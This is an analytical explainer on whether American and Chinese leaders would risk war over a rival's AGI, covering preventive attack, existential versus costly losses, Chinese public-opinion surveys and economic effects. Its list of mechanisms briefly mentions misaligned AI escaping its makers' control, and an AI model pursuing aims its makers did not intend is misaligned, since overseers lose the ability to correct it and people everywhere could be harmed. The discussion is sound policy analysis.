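# What Chinese and American leaders each stand to lose from a rival's AGI

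## Background: why a rival's AGI might be treated as a reason for war

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. American companies are openly trying to build it, Chinese companies are some months behind them, and strategists disagree about whether either government would use force to keep the other from building it first. The answer depends partly on military factors and partly on how much the leaders in Beijing and Washington expect to lose if the other side succeeds. Leaders who expect a setback will usually spend more and try to catch up, but leaders who expect the end of their rule, or of their country, may accept a risk of war.

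### Terms

Definitions of AGI differ. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the threshold at the level of the most competent humans. The papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania, mostly use the term for a system that does valuable tasks at least as well as a person, across a broad range of work and with some autonomy. A few researchers think AGI already exists. This disagreement matters in practice because governments have no agreed test for whether a rival has built AGI.

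Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many writers expect it to follow AGI quickly, because an AI that can do an AI researcher's job can help to build its own successor. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the example of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed and is copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies together sped up progress only tenfold, ten years of AI development would fit into one. On these figures, a country that started six months before its rival would make five years' worth of progress at the old rate before the rival began. Nobody knows whether this would happen, and sceptics point out that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production. But the possibility explains why strategists worry about leads of a few months, which would hardly matter in most technologies.

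A country's stake in the race is what it would lose if the rival got AGI first, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Any slowdown in Chinese growth that would have happened anyway is not part of China's stake. Resolve is how much loss and risk an actor will accept to get its way. Credibility is how strongly the target of a threat believes that the other side would carry it out.

A tenant's dispute with her landlord shows how a threat, the burden of carrying it out and the stake behind it are related. She tells him that she will move out if he raises the rent. Moving would mean renting a van, paying a new deposit and losing two weekends. If the rise is ten dollars a month, he will not believe her, because leaving would hurt her more than paying. If it is five hundred dollars, he probably will. Only her stake differs between the two cases. The landlord also cannot see her bank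 account, and she has good reason to exaggerate how much a small rise would hurt her. Governments have the same difficulty judging each other's stakes.

The threat at issue between the United States and China is a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who contributed a chapter to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, applies the term broadly to armed force and related means, such as cyberattacks, that a state uses to weaken an adversary before a possible conflict. An attack on an AI programme could target data centres, chip factories, power plants, the models themselves or the people who build them, using methods that range from hidden sabotage to assassination and missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues note that American officials seriously considered a preventive attack in the early 1960s to cripple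 China's nuclear programme.

### The claim that set off the debate

In March 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues argued that if one state raced toward a monopoly on advanced AI, other "states will not sit by quietly". They reasoned that the racing state would endanger everyone's survival if it lost control of its AI, and its rivals' survival if it kept control of a powerful enough one. They concluded that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", and from this they developed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal under which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Their argument depends on leaders on both sides seeing their survival at stake. But survival can mean that of a population, a state, a regime or one leader's hold on office, and Chinese and American leaders may fear for different ones.

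Some political scientists doubt that AGI would threaten a great power's survival. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would not let any state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival or fully shield itself from a nuclear attack. Even a country with far better weapons and a far richer economy could not safely invade a nuclear power, and any threat it made over an important matter would carry a nuclear risk. If Fearon is right, the United States and China would each lose much less to the other's AGI than talk of survival implies.

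Leaders might not accept that reassurance, though. Mueller argues in the same volume that stability depends more on what decision-makers expect AGI to do than on what it can do. He thinks leaders could be very strongly tempted to launch a preventive attack if they expect that falling too far behind would threaten their state's survival or its position as a leading power. A government may fear one of these losses far more than the other.

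Rendall and colleagues take a position between these two. States that feared a rival's decisive advantage have started preventive wars, but the paper gives several reasons to doubt that AGI would lead to one: policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a strike might fail to stop the rival's programme, and it is hard to picture a government going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. Yet in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war over a shift in the balance of power. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be most likely to take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI systems had begun to improve themselves rapidly. The science-fiction objection has also weakened. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a note of December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds treat such self-improvement as central to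 the debate over American technology controls on China.

### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

American laboratories lead in AI. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average over that period, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared recent American and Chinese models in November on tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first.

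The leading American companies mostly keep their models proprietary. The best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the learned numbers that make a model work, and anyone with enough hardware can run and alter them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several of these Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model, which a Beijing company released in June, about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December, a lag of six months. In offensive cyber skills, it matched an American model only four months older. In April, CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind.

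In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which upset these estimates for a time. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of front-end coding, which produces what a website's visitors see. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up. But British and American government testers found the model well below the latest frontier models at hacking tasks, as reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In *On Kimi K3*, the AI commentator thezvi guessed that the overall lag was six months, but added that the months are "denser" than they used to be. As progress speeds up, the same lag in months means a larger difference in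 ability.

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, measured the gap in performance rather than months and put it at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. Such a figure depends heavily on the choice of test. On one of CAISI's school mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and the best American model scored 100. On a harder test, which involved rewriting software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and the best American model scored 80. The estimates in months are a better guide to how long one side would have AGI before the other, although they leave out whatever either country's laboratories have not released.

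The United States leads China by more in computing power than in model quality. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by performance, in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. In November 2026 Washington tightened its export rules further, stopping Chinese companies from remotely using Nvidia chips in other countries, chiefly Malaysia. The companies had legally obtained up to a quarter of their computing power this way, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026). The next day, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China's lag could reach nine months. He blamed the export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger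 model's output.

### Who has more reason to feel threatened

A rival's AGI is a nearer prospect for leaders in Beijing than for those in Washington. If the United States keeps its lead, an American company will build AGI first, using chips that Washington is trying to keep from China. American rhetoric adds to the pressure. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese official who took it literally would have to consider what losing would mean for China.

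China's position gives its leaders more cause for fear, but only evidence about their beliefs can show whether they are afraid. Mueller suggests that they might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. An attack would make little sense under this "fast follower" plan, because it would wreck the research that China hoped to exploit. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control and wield a private company's AGI. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

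The roles could also reverse. Axios reported that before Kimi K3, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. That one release shook their confidence. Gul points out that dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models, so surprises are more likely and no single firm's failure would take China out of the race. One of these companies, the food-delivery firm Meituan, trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, and export controls on American hardware would do little to prevent another such model. If a Chinese laboratory were the first to automate AI research, American leaders would face a widening gap. The United States could also reach AGI first and still fall behind if Chinese industry and the Chinese military put the technology to use faster.

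Mueller notes that a state that already had AGI might also strike a competitor to preserve its advantage. American leaders could consider a preventive attack even while ahead, because they feared losing their lead.

### The order of the judgement

For the Chinese Communist Party, a rival's AGI would threaten economic growth, social stability and national rejuvenation (its goal of restoring China to wealth, power and unity, Taiwan included, by 2049). For American leaders, it would threaten primacy (being the most powerful state, with the greatest say over international rules), the alliances that support that primacy, and the country's technological lead.

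Someone judging whether either government would risk war over the other's AGI project can work through the questions below in order. They will have to make an assumption about what AGI would actually do, and should explain how much their answer depends on it.

1. Which losses would be existential, in the sense of ending a leader's rule, a regime, a state or a population, and which would only be costly?
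2. What do China's leaders believe they would lose, first in growth, jobs and public support, and then in Party control and the prospect of taking Taiwan?
3. What do American leaders believe they would lose in primacy, alliances and technology?
4. Do both governments behave as if they believed it? Like the tenant, they have reasons to exaggerate.
5. How believable does a threat become once the stakes are set against the cost of carrying it out and its chance of success?
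6. Whose threat to attack an AI project would the other side believe?
7. Can the leading state make a rival's attack less likely by lowering what that rival stands to lose?

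## How to tell an existential loss from a costly one

The same event can be existential for one loser and only costly for another. Defeat in the First World War cost Kaiser Wilhelm II his throne, and he fled to the Netherlands in November 1918. The loss was existential for his rule and for the German monarchy, but Germany carried on as a republic. Anyone who claims that a rival's AGI would threaten a country's survival should be able to answer four questions:

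1. Who would lose: the leader, the ruling party, the state or the population?
2. What is the comparison? Worse off than in which other future?
3. By what route would the rival's AGI cause the loss?
4. Could the loser recover?

Writers on this subject commonly make two errors. First, they treat "the country" as a single actor. For example, Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, says that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI. The free world contains dozens of governments and many hundreds of millions of people, and the phrase leaves unclear which of them would cease to exist. Second, they call any large loss existential. A country that permanently lost a tenth of its income would suffer badly, but it would still have its government, its army and its people.

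### Who would lose

A leader can lose office, freedom or life. A ruling party can lose power, a state can lose its territory or independence, and people can lose their lives. One of these losses often happens without the others.

The leader's own fate needs separate attention because leaders decide whether to go to war. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) compares regular removals from office, which follow the country's normal rules, as when a leader loses an election, with irregular ones, which involve force or the threat of it, usually in a coup. About 8 percent of leaders removed regularly suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80 percent of those removed irregularly. Goemans's explanation is that people who seize power have good reason to stop their predecessor from gathering supporters and coming back. The figures come from Archigos, a dataset compiled by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza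 that covers leaders in 188 countries between 1875 and 2004 and includes each leader's personal fate a year after losing office.

Goemans sorted these cases by how the leader left office, not by type of regime. A party chief who retires under party rules counts as a regular exit, just as a defeated president does, so the 80 percent figure is not the risk for every authoritarian leader. But an American president can be fairly sure of a regular exit, because elections and term limits provide one. In a one-party state, the people who apply the succession rules can also break them, so a leader there can be less sure of a regular exit.

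The way a leader risks losing office affects decisions about war. Goemans found that international conflict barely changed a leader's risk of regular removal but significantly changed the risk of irregular removal. He concluded that only leaders who fear being overthrown have a motive to start a conflict to stay in office. In 1978 the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin, facing a revolt in his own army, sent soldiers into Tanzania in pursuit of the rebels. Contemporaries thought his main purpose was to deal with the threat from his own forces.

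The University of Rochester's *Leaders and Conflict*, a summary of Goemans's research, reports that leaders who lose a war are significantly more likely to suffer exile, jail or death than leaders who never fought one. A leader who expected a rival's AGI to bring on a coup would have a personal reason to start a war to stop it, but also to fear losing that war. These findings are averages, and more than half of the years in the dataset came before nuclear weapons existed, so they don't measure the risk to a particular Chinese or American leader. But they show why two leaders whose states face the same loss may accept very different risks to avoid it.

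### Compared with what

How much a leader stands to lose from a rival's AGI depends on the alternative the leader has in mind. To Beijing, the loss from an American AGI looks larger if the alternative is China building AGI first than if it is both countries building it within a few months of each other. Switching between these comparisons within an argument can exaggerate the loss.

A leader considering a preventive attack needs a narrower comparison, between the rival getting AGI sooner and getting it later. If a Chinese attack set the American programme back by a year, American AGI would still arrive, probably in the hands of a much more hostile government. The benefit of the attack would be whatever China could do with that year.

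*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, divides the competition into four phases. First both states are pursuing AGI, then one is close to it, then only one has it, and finally both do. A country that came second would suffer most of its losses in the third phase. If Chinese laboratories stay six to nine months behind, that phase would last less than a year, unless American AI widened the gap by improving itself. Stokes adds that the phases might blur together, because AGI may not arrive at a single moment that outsiders can observe. Leaders would then have to guess how far behind they were.

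### By which route

CNAS proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China:

- Economic growth and productive capacity. A country that could add skilled workers by running more software would produce more, and would have more to spend on everything else, including weapons.
- Influence over the global information environment. If people in many countries relied on one state's AI systems for news and advice, that state would have a say in what they believed.
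- New military capabilities. These might include better cyberattacks, or better ways of finding an enemy's hidden forces.
- Large-scale misalignment or loss of control. A misaligned AI pursues aims that its makers did not intend. If they could not stop it, people in every country might suffer.
- Downstream political effects. Mass unemployment could turn voters or party members against a government, for instance, and allies could drift toward the country with the better technology.

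A rival's military breakthrough might end a state if it removed the state's ability to retaliate, but growing more slowly than a rival does not by itself end a state. For a leader or ruling party, the political effects of a rival's AGI may be the most dangerous, since a government can fall without the country losing territory.

Loss of control is the hardest mechanism to classify. It could be existential for whole populations, the largest loss of all, but it is not automatically a reason to fear a rival's AGI in particular. If disaster were equally likely whichever country built AGI first, a rival's victory would not increase the danger. A leader has a stake in who finishes first only if he thinks the rival would be more careless than his own laboratories, or that racing makes everyone careless. In the second case, slowing both sides down would help more than winning.

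CNAS also warns that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state with AGI would have to find valuable tasks it could do at a lower cost than the alternatives, which the report argues could sometimes prove unworkable. If an AGI designed a better submarine, the state would still need years to build it. The report describes its method as informed speculation and assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists. Its mechanisms are therefore a checklist of possible routes, with no estimate of how likely each one is.

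In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, RAND vice president Mitre (2025) separates two military dangers that CNAS puts under one heading. One is a sudden "wonder weapon", such as an ability to break through an enemy's cyber defences so completely that the first strike decides the conflict. The other is a gradual shift in the military balance as armed forces adopt AGI at scale, which gives the weaker side time to respond. Mitre also lists AGI that teaches non-experts to make dangerous weapons, a threat that could come from terrorists whatever a hostile government plans. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security leaders, adds that AI could make a state better at understanding a changing situation and adapting to it. A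 government with that advantage might outmanoeuvre its rival without any new weapon.

History offers little support for the idea that a sudden cyberattack could bring down a state. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* points out that cyberattacks have done real damage but have never disabled an adversary's whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every incentive to use all the cyber weapons it had. The paper argues that defences against human hackers, such as air gaps, which keep a computer off every outside network, would also limit an AGI. Past attacks by people are an imperfect guide to what a much more capable attacker could do. Still, anyone who claims that a state would fall to an AGI-directed cyberattack has to explain how the attack would reach the systems that keep that state's nuclear forces working.

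### Could the loser recover?

A loss that a country can recover from in ten years is less serious than an equally large one that is permanent. The most alarming forecasts assume that the first state to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all others and to keep that position. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes leaders racing because they expect an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage. But an overwhelming advantage can be temporary. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, and the Soviet state survived the American monopoly.

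CNAS evidently thinks the United States could recover from coming second. It suggests an exercise on when to intervene against a Chinese AGI project, but it also advises Washington to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. That advice makes sense only if the United States would still be able to act on it.

A state can recover from a loss that ends its leader's career. The country can take twenty years to catch up, but a leader whose colleagues blame him in the second year for its failure will not be in office by then.

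### Core interests, red lines and vital interests

Both countries traditionally list what matters most to them. China's 2011 white paper, *China's Peaceful Development*, named six "core interests". According to China Daily, it defined them more clearly than its 2005 predecessor. Xi Jinping gave President Joe Biden a shorter list in Lima in November 2024. Xinhua's *Xi says U.S. must not cross four red lines* (2024) reported that Xi called on the United States not to challenge or cross any of the four.

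The best-known American list of "vital" interests came from the Commission on America's National Interests (2000), a private, bipartisan group organised by Harvard's Belfer Center, the Nixon Center and RAND. The commission, which wanted to influence the 2000 presidential and congressional campaigns, named five such interests (Tully, 2000).

| China's core interests, 2011 | Xi's red lines, 2024 | American vital interests, 2000 |
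|---|---|---|
| State sovereignty | The Taiwan question | No nuclear, chemical or biological attacks on the US or its forces abroad |
| National security | Democracy and human rights | Survival and cooperation of allies |
| Territorial integrity | China's path and system | No hostile powers among neighbouring countries |
| National reunification | China's development right | Stable global trade, energy and financial systems |
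| The constitutional political system and social stability | | Productive relations with Russia and China |
| Basic safeguards for sustainable economic and social development | | |

China's lists of core interests combine interests whose loss would hurt different parties. Sovereignty and territory belong to the state. The political system belongs to the Communist Party, and Chinascope's *What Does China Tell the World in Its Peaceful Development White Paper?* interprets that item as the Party's reign. It largely overlaps with political security, the Party's term for the safety of its rule. Economic development matters to the population directly and to the Party indirectly. Feng's *What Are China's Core Interests?* (2014) notes scholars' view that the interests support one another but can also conflict. A war for reunification, for example, could wreck economic development, and the white paper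 did not rank its six interests by importance.

None of the red lines mentions AI or a rival's technological lead. The closest is the right to development. In the readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi also objected to one country depriving the other of that right to keep its leading status. By this wording, American export controls on chips come closer to crossing the line than an American AGI would. An AGI would cross one of the lines only if it had some further effect, such as threatening Party rule or China's claim to Taiwan.

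Leaders also use red lines to bargain. An analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations described Xi's four red lines as an attempt to set the terms for relations during Donald Trump's second administration. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Xi had already underscored the same four when he met Biden in Bali in 2022, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Their repetition over several years suggests that Xi's position is settled, but it does not show how much he would risk to defend it.

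The American commission ranked the country's interests in four grades, according to an Office of Justice Programs abstract of its work. Losing a "vital" interest would endanger the country's survival, while damage to an "extremely important" one would harm the United States without endangering its survival. Below these are "important" and "secondary" interests. The commission's list does not consistently follow this distinction between the top two grades, which resembles the one between existential and costly losses. It counts preventing a collapse of world trade as a vital interest, although the United States would survive such a collapse, with severe harm to Americans.

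Official usage is just as broad. *America's Vital Interests in Europe*, a chapter of a US defence strategy document, defines vital interests by their importance to the nation's "survival, safety, and vitality". It includes the territory of allies and the protection of critical infrastructure from paralysing attack. The Hart–Rudman Commission, chartered by Defense Secretary William Cohen, drew a clearer distinction in 2000 by separating "survival" interests from "critical" and "significant" ones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. When an American official calls something vital, it may be unclear which of these grades the official means.

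Lists also change with the political mood. The commission's first report, in 1996, counted preventing a "hostile hegemon" in Europe or Asia as a vital interest. China would have fit that description if AGI had given it control of its region. By 2000 the commission had replaced that item with productive relations with Russia and China, because it wanted to describe both countries more positively. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing U.S. Vital National Security Interests* (2026) names only three vital interests: defending the homeland, successfully concluding a major war, and keeping air and sea lanes open. It does not include being the world's most powerful state, although the United States might struggle to secure the other three without that status. Private panels and think tanks do not decide whether to go to war, so their lists are weaker evidence of what leaders believe than Xi's words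 to Biden.

### A worked example: faster growth with deterrence intact

Suppose two nuclear powers have economies of equal size, each growing at 4 percent a year. One builds AGI, and its growth rate rises to 8 percent. Its AGI does not weaken the other's nuclear deterrent.

The loss depends first on how long the slower country goes without AGI. If it never gets AGI, the rival's economy is 46 percent larger after ten years and twice as large after a little more than 18. If it builds its own AGI after one year and its growth doubles too, the gap stops widening at about 4 percent. A leader who quotes the ten-year figure assumes that his country would go ten years without AGI.

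The slower country's population is in no danger from any of this. Its economy still grows at 4 percent, so its people are no poorer than they would have been, unless the rival's companies drive theirs out of business. The state also survives, because an invasion would still risk nuclear retaliation, but it loses influence. If both governments spend the same share of national income on their armed forces, the rival outspends it by 46 percent after ten years. The rival can also offer bigger loans and a bigger market to countries that have not chosen a side. The slower state might have to give way over distant territory that it would not risk nuclear war to keep. These losses are costly, some of them very costly, but the state could recover most of them by building or copying AGI.

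For the leader and the ruling party, the answer depends on domestic politics. The growth gap would remove them from power only if it caused a strong enough grievance. The government could prevent this in several ways, such as borrowing to create jobs or blaming foreign sanctions. If it failed, an elected president would probably lose the next election and go home, while a leader overthrown by his own generals might go to prison. Only the second leader would have a strong personal reason to risk a war, even with the same growth figures.

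Falling behind could be an existential loss for a state that can no longer rely on its nuclear deterrent. If the rival's AGI could locate all of the slower country's missile submarines and mobile launchers, the rival could threaten to disarm it. Even a one-year lead might then be long enough to force concessions that the slower country could never reverse.

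## Chinese leaders: growth, jobs and public support

In the worked example, slower growth endangered a government only if it gave people a strong enough grievance. Many observers think the Chinese Communist Party is vulnerable in this way. The party faces no rivals in elections, so it relies heavily on performance legitimacy, meaning that people accept its rule because it delivers results such as growth and order. *Economic Legitimation in a New Era* calls China arguably the world's best example of an authoritarian state that wins popularity through the economy. In *Shooting the Suns*, Bequelin (2026) estimates that China's economy grew about a hundredfold between the late 1970s and the early 2020s. The BBC's *Xi Jinping is worried about the economy* describes stable prosperity as the reward that a repressive regime offered while keeping the threat of punishment.

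If this account is right, an American AGI could endanger the Party without any attack on China. The AGI would have to slow China's growth, the slowdown would have to turn people against the Party, and their anger would have to be strong enough to bring it down. Of these three steps, the link between growth and support has the most evidence.

### What people tell interviewers

Harvard's Ash Center ran the longest independent series of surveys on how Chinese people rate their government. *Understanding CCP Resilience* (Cunningham, Saich and Turiel, 2020) describes eight rounds between 2003 and 2016, in which a Chinese polling firm interviewed more than 31,000 people face to face in cities and villages. Respondents rated each level of government on a four-point scale. The share satisfied with the central government rose from 86.1 to 93.1 percent, and the share satisfied with township governments,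 the lowest level, rose from 43.6 to 70.2 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that satisfaction follows real changes in people's material well-being, and they warn that slower growth could undermine it. But during their surveys, growth fell from about 14 percent in 2007 to under 7 percent in 2016, while satisfaction with the central government edged up from 92.3 to 93.1 percent. Incomes were still rising, and the government was doing other things that people liked. Satisfaction with local government rose most among poorer people and in inland regions, largely because of public services such as health care, education and roads. During Xi Jinping's campaign against corruption, the share of people who considered local officials clean rose from 35.4 percent in 2011 to 65.3 percent in 2016.

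Researchers disagree about which economic results matter most for public support. In a review of the field, *What We Know About Public Opinion in China, and Why It Matters* (2025), the Princeton political scientist Rory Truex stresses the growth of a person's own income. *Looking forward and looking backward*, a study of economic opinions and support for the regime, found that views of the national economy had more effect than household finances. If Truex is right, an American lead in AGI would hurt the Party only once it affected people's wages, but if national performance matters more, a public defeat could hurt the Party earlier. In *The Domestic Political Consequences of Global Economic Expansion in Rising Powers* (2021), Tan, Steinberg and McDowell argue that leaders of a rising power gain support when its bid for global economic leadership succeeds. China's leaders could miss out on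 that support if they lost the AGI race.

### How a list experiment uncovers hidden opposition

People who live under a repressive government may not tell an interviewer what they think of it. A list experiment lets them answer without revealing their own view. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group reads three harmless statements, such as "I would like to travel more". The other reads the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the Party's leadership". Each person reports only how many statements they agree with.

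Suppose the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.2. The groups should feel the same way about the harmless statements, so the extra 0.7 means about 70 percent of the second group agreed with the sensitive one. If 95 percent say they support the Party when asked directly, about 25 percentage points of that support are probably insincere. Nobody can tell whether a particular person agreed with the sensitive statement, unless that person agreed with every statement or with none.

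In a 2018 working paper, *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, Robinson and Tannenberg used four list experiments in an online survey in China. They estimated that direct questions overstated support by 16 to 22 points, and that wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents hid their views most. The published 2019 version gave a larger figure, which Truex reports as 24.5 to 26.5 percent of respondents. According to Hickel, in *Support for government in China*, confidence in the national government was 66 percent after correcting for this.

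Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found a similar gap in a study published in 2024. They surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and another 2,000 that November, with quotas to match the census. Truex reports that about 95 percent supported Xi when asked directly, but only 65 to 70 percent did in the list experiment. Agreement that China's system of government is best fell further, from more than 85 percent to just over half. When asked directly, only 8 percent of those unwilling to protest gave fear of the consequences as their reason. In the list experiment, nearly 40 percent of all respondents indicated that fear kept them from protesting.

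Other list experiments have found smaller gaps. Hickel cites one by Wenfang Tang in which estimated trust in the national government was only four points lower than when people were asked directly, and another by Nicholson and Huang that put support for the central government at 77 percent. The method is also imprecise. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error is typically seven or eight points, compared with one or two for a direct question. Online samples contain too many young, urban and educated people, and respondents who think the state is watching their phones may hide their views even in a list experiment. Truex concludes that surveys almost certainly inflate support for the Party, but that the Party still has broad support and is probably not on the brink of collapse.

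Fear also makes it harder for the Party's leaders to know how much support they have. They may therefore worry about public anger more than the evidence warrants, or fail to notice it until people protest in the streets.

### Growing pessimism about getting ahead

Support for the government may also depend on whether people think hard work is rewarded. Most people in the sociologist Martin Whyte's surveys in China thought that the rich had earned their money and that they could get ahead themselves. Whyte found little sign of the "social volcano" that some observers in the 2000s said would erupt as the gap between rich and poor widened.

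That confidence has since weakened. Alisky, Rozelle and Whyte compared surveys from 2004, 2009 and 2014 with three from 2023 in *Getting Ahead in Today's China*. Mazzocco and Kennedy give the details in *Is It Me or the Economic System?* Each earlier survey interviewed between 2,507 and 3,267 people in person, and the 2023 surveys reached about 33,000 people online. The share who agreed that effort is always rewarded in China fell from 62 to 28 percent. In the earlier surveys, respondents most often blamed poverty on a lack of ability or effort, or on poor education. By 2023, unequal opportunity had become the most common explanation, and an unfair economic structure had risen from ninth place to third.

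Part of the change may come from the switch to online surveys. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese now more likely blame being poor inequality unfair system study shows*, the researchers ran the 2023 surveys through the payment app Alipay, whose users may differ from people who answer the door to an interviewer. The timing may matter too, because China had only just ended its harsh pandemic controls. A 2025 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center found a more optimistic public. Dong, Kafura and colleagues report in *Chinese Public Broadly Confident in China's Economy* that people were generally confident about the economy despite the property slump and slower consumer spending. The survey used direct questions, though, so it may overstate people's confidence.

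Pessimism matters politically because people who blame the system for their poverty have more reason to turn against the government than people who blame themselves. But Alisky, Rozelle and Whyte see no imminent threat to political stability. Mazzocco and Kennedy expect discontented people to work less hard, avoid attention or leave the country rather than protest, which is dangerous. They also expect these people to spend and invest less, which would slow growth further.

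### What the Party has already survived

China's economic growth has fallen by about two-thirds since its peak of about 14 percent in 2007. It was 4.6 percent in the first nine months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026). The government's target for the year is 4.5 to 5.0 percent, its lowest in decades according to AFP's *China's third-quarter growth narrowly beats forecasts*.

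The property slump has caused much of the damage. Investment in property development fell by 20.6 percent in those nine months from a year earlier, according to official figures in *中国发布丨国家统计局* (2026), on the state news portal 中国网. Many families keep most of their savings in their homes, so falling prices make them feel poorer. Prices have almost stopped falling in the largest cities. In October, new homes in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen cost only 0.1 percent less than a year before, while those in smaller "third-tier" cities cost 3.6 percent less, according to Xinhua's *Major Chinese cities continue to see narrowed home price declines in October* (2026).

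Young people have also had trouble finding work. Unemployment among those aged 16 to 24 reached 18.9 percent in August, matching the record under the current counting method, Cheng reported in *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (2026). Among people aged 30 to 59, it was 3.9 percent. The youth rate usually jumps in late summer, when graduates start looking for jobs. An earlier series passed 20 percent before the government removed students from the sample, according to *China at risk of increased youth joblessness as labour distress spreads* (2026).

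The Party has stayed in power through all of this, so its rule does not depend on fast growth. It is less clear whether it could survive a lasting fall in living standards today. It outlasted the famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed tens of millions of people, but it has not faced a lasting fall since its market reforms began in 1978. Real disposable income per person still rose by 4.4 percent in the first nine months of 2026. Growth also slowed gradually, by about half a percentage point a year on average, which gave the Party time to lower its targets and change how it describes success. Official statements now praise "innovation-driven, high-quality development", a standard that an economy can meet while growing slowly.

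The crisis of 1989 suggests that sudden hardship is more dangerous than a low growth rate. China's economy had grown quickly for a decade, but prices rose by nearly a fifth in 1988, and the Party's leaders disagreed about how to handle the protesters in Tiananmen Square.

### How an American AGI could slow China's growth

China could lose export markets. American companies would probably first use AGI to cut the cost of software, design and management. If AGI could also run robots well, these companies could make goods at home that they now buy from China. Chinese factories would lose orders and cut jobs, and their workers would spend less in local shops. China is particularly exposed to this loss now because foreign demand is making up for weak spending at home. In the first nine months of 2026, exports grew by 16.4 percent and retail sales of consumer goods by only 1.1 percent, according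 to 中国网.

Exports in that period were worth 23.2 trillion yuan, or about 22 percent of GDP. If China lost a quarter of them, the direct loss would be somewhat less than 5.4 percent of GDP, because some of the exports' value comes from imported parts. Spread over five years, the loss would cut annual growth from 4.6 percent to about 3.5 percent, a kind of slowdown the Party has already survived. If it all came in one year, the economy would shrink slightly, and job losses would add to the damage.

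A sudden loss of this size is unlikely, because the United States would need years to build the factories. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that American robotics firms may struggle to match China's ability to produce at scale. An America made richer by AGI might also buy more Chinese goods.

China could also become dependent on American AI. If American companies sold access to their AGI, many Chinese firms would want it, and China's economy would probably grow faster. But part of the profit would go to the United States, and Chinese AI developers would lose customers and the revenue to build their next models. An American supplier, or the US government, could later raise the price or cut off the service. For now, Chinese firms can fall back on free domestic models, which Chan notes are used even by some American companies, including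 Airbnb. But these models would be a poor substitute if only the American systems could do the most valuable work.

The United States could instead deny China access to AGI services from the start. Chinese companies would have to work with weaker models while their competitors' costs fell. They would lose sales, first abroad and then perhaps at home, leaving less money for the research they needed to catch up. Washington already restricts China's access to advanced chips. Chan thinks the restrictions have slowed Chinese AI in the short term but may speed up China's chip industry in the longer term. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, and by 2025 Chinese suppliers had nearly 41 percent. A ban on AGI services would therefore hurt China most in the years before it had a substitute.

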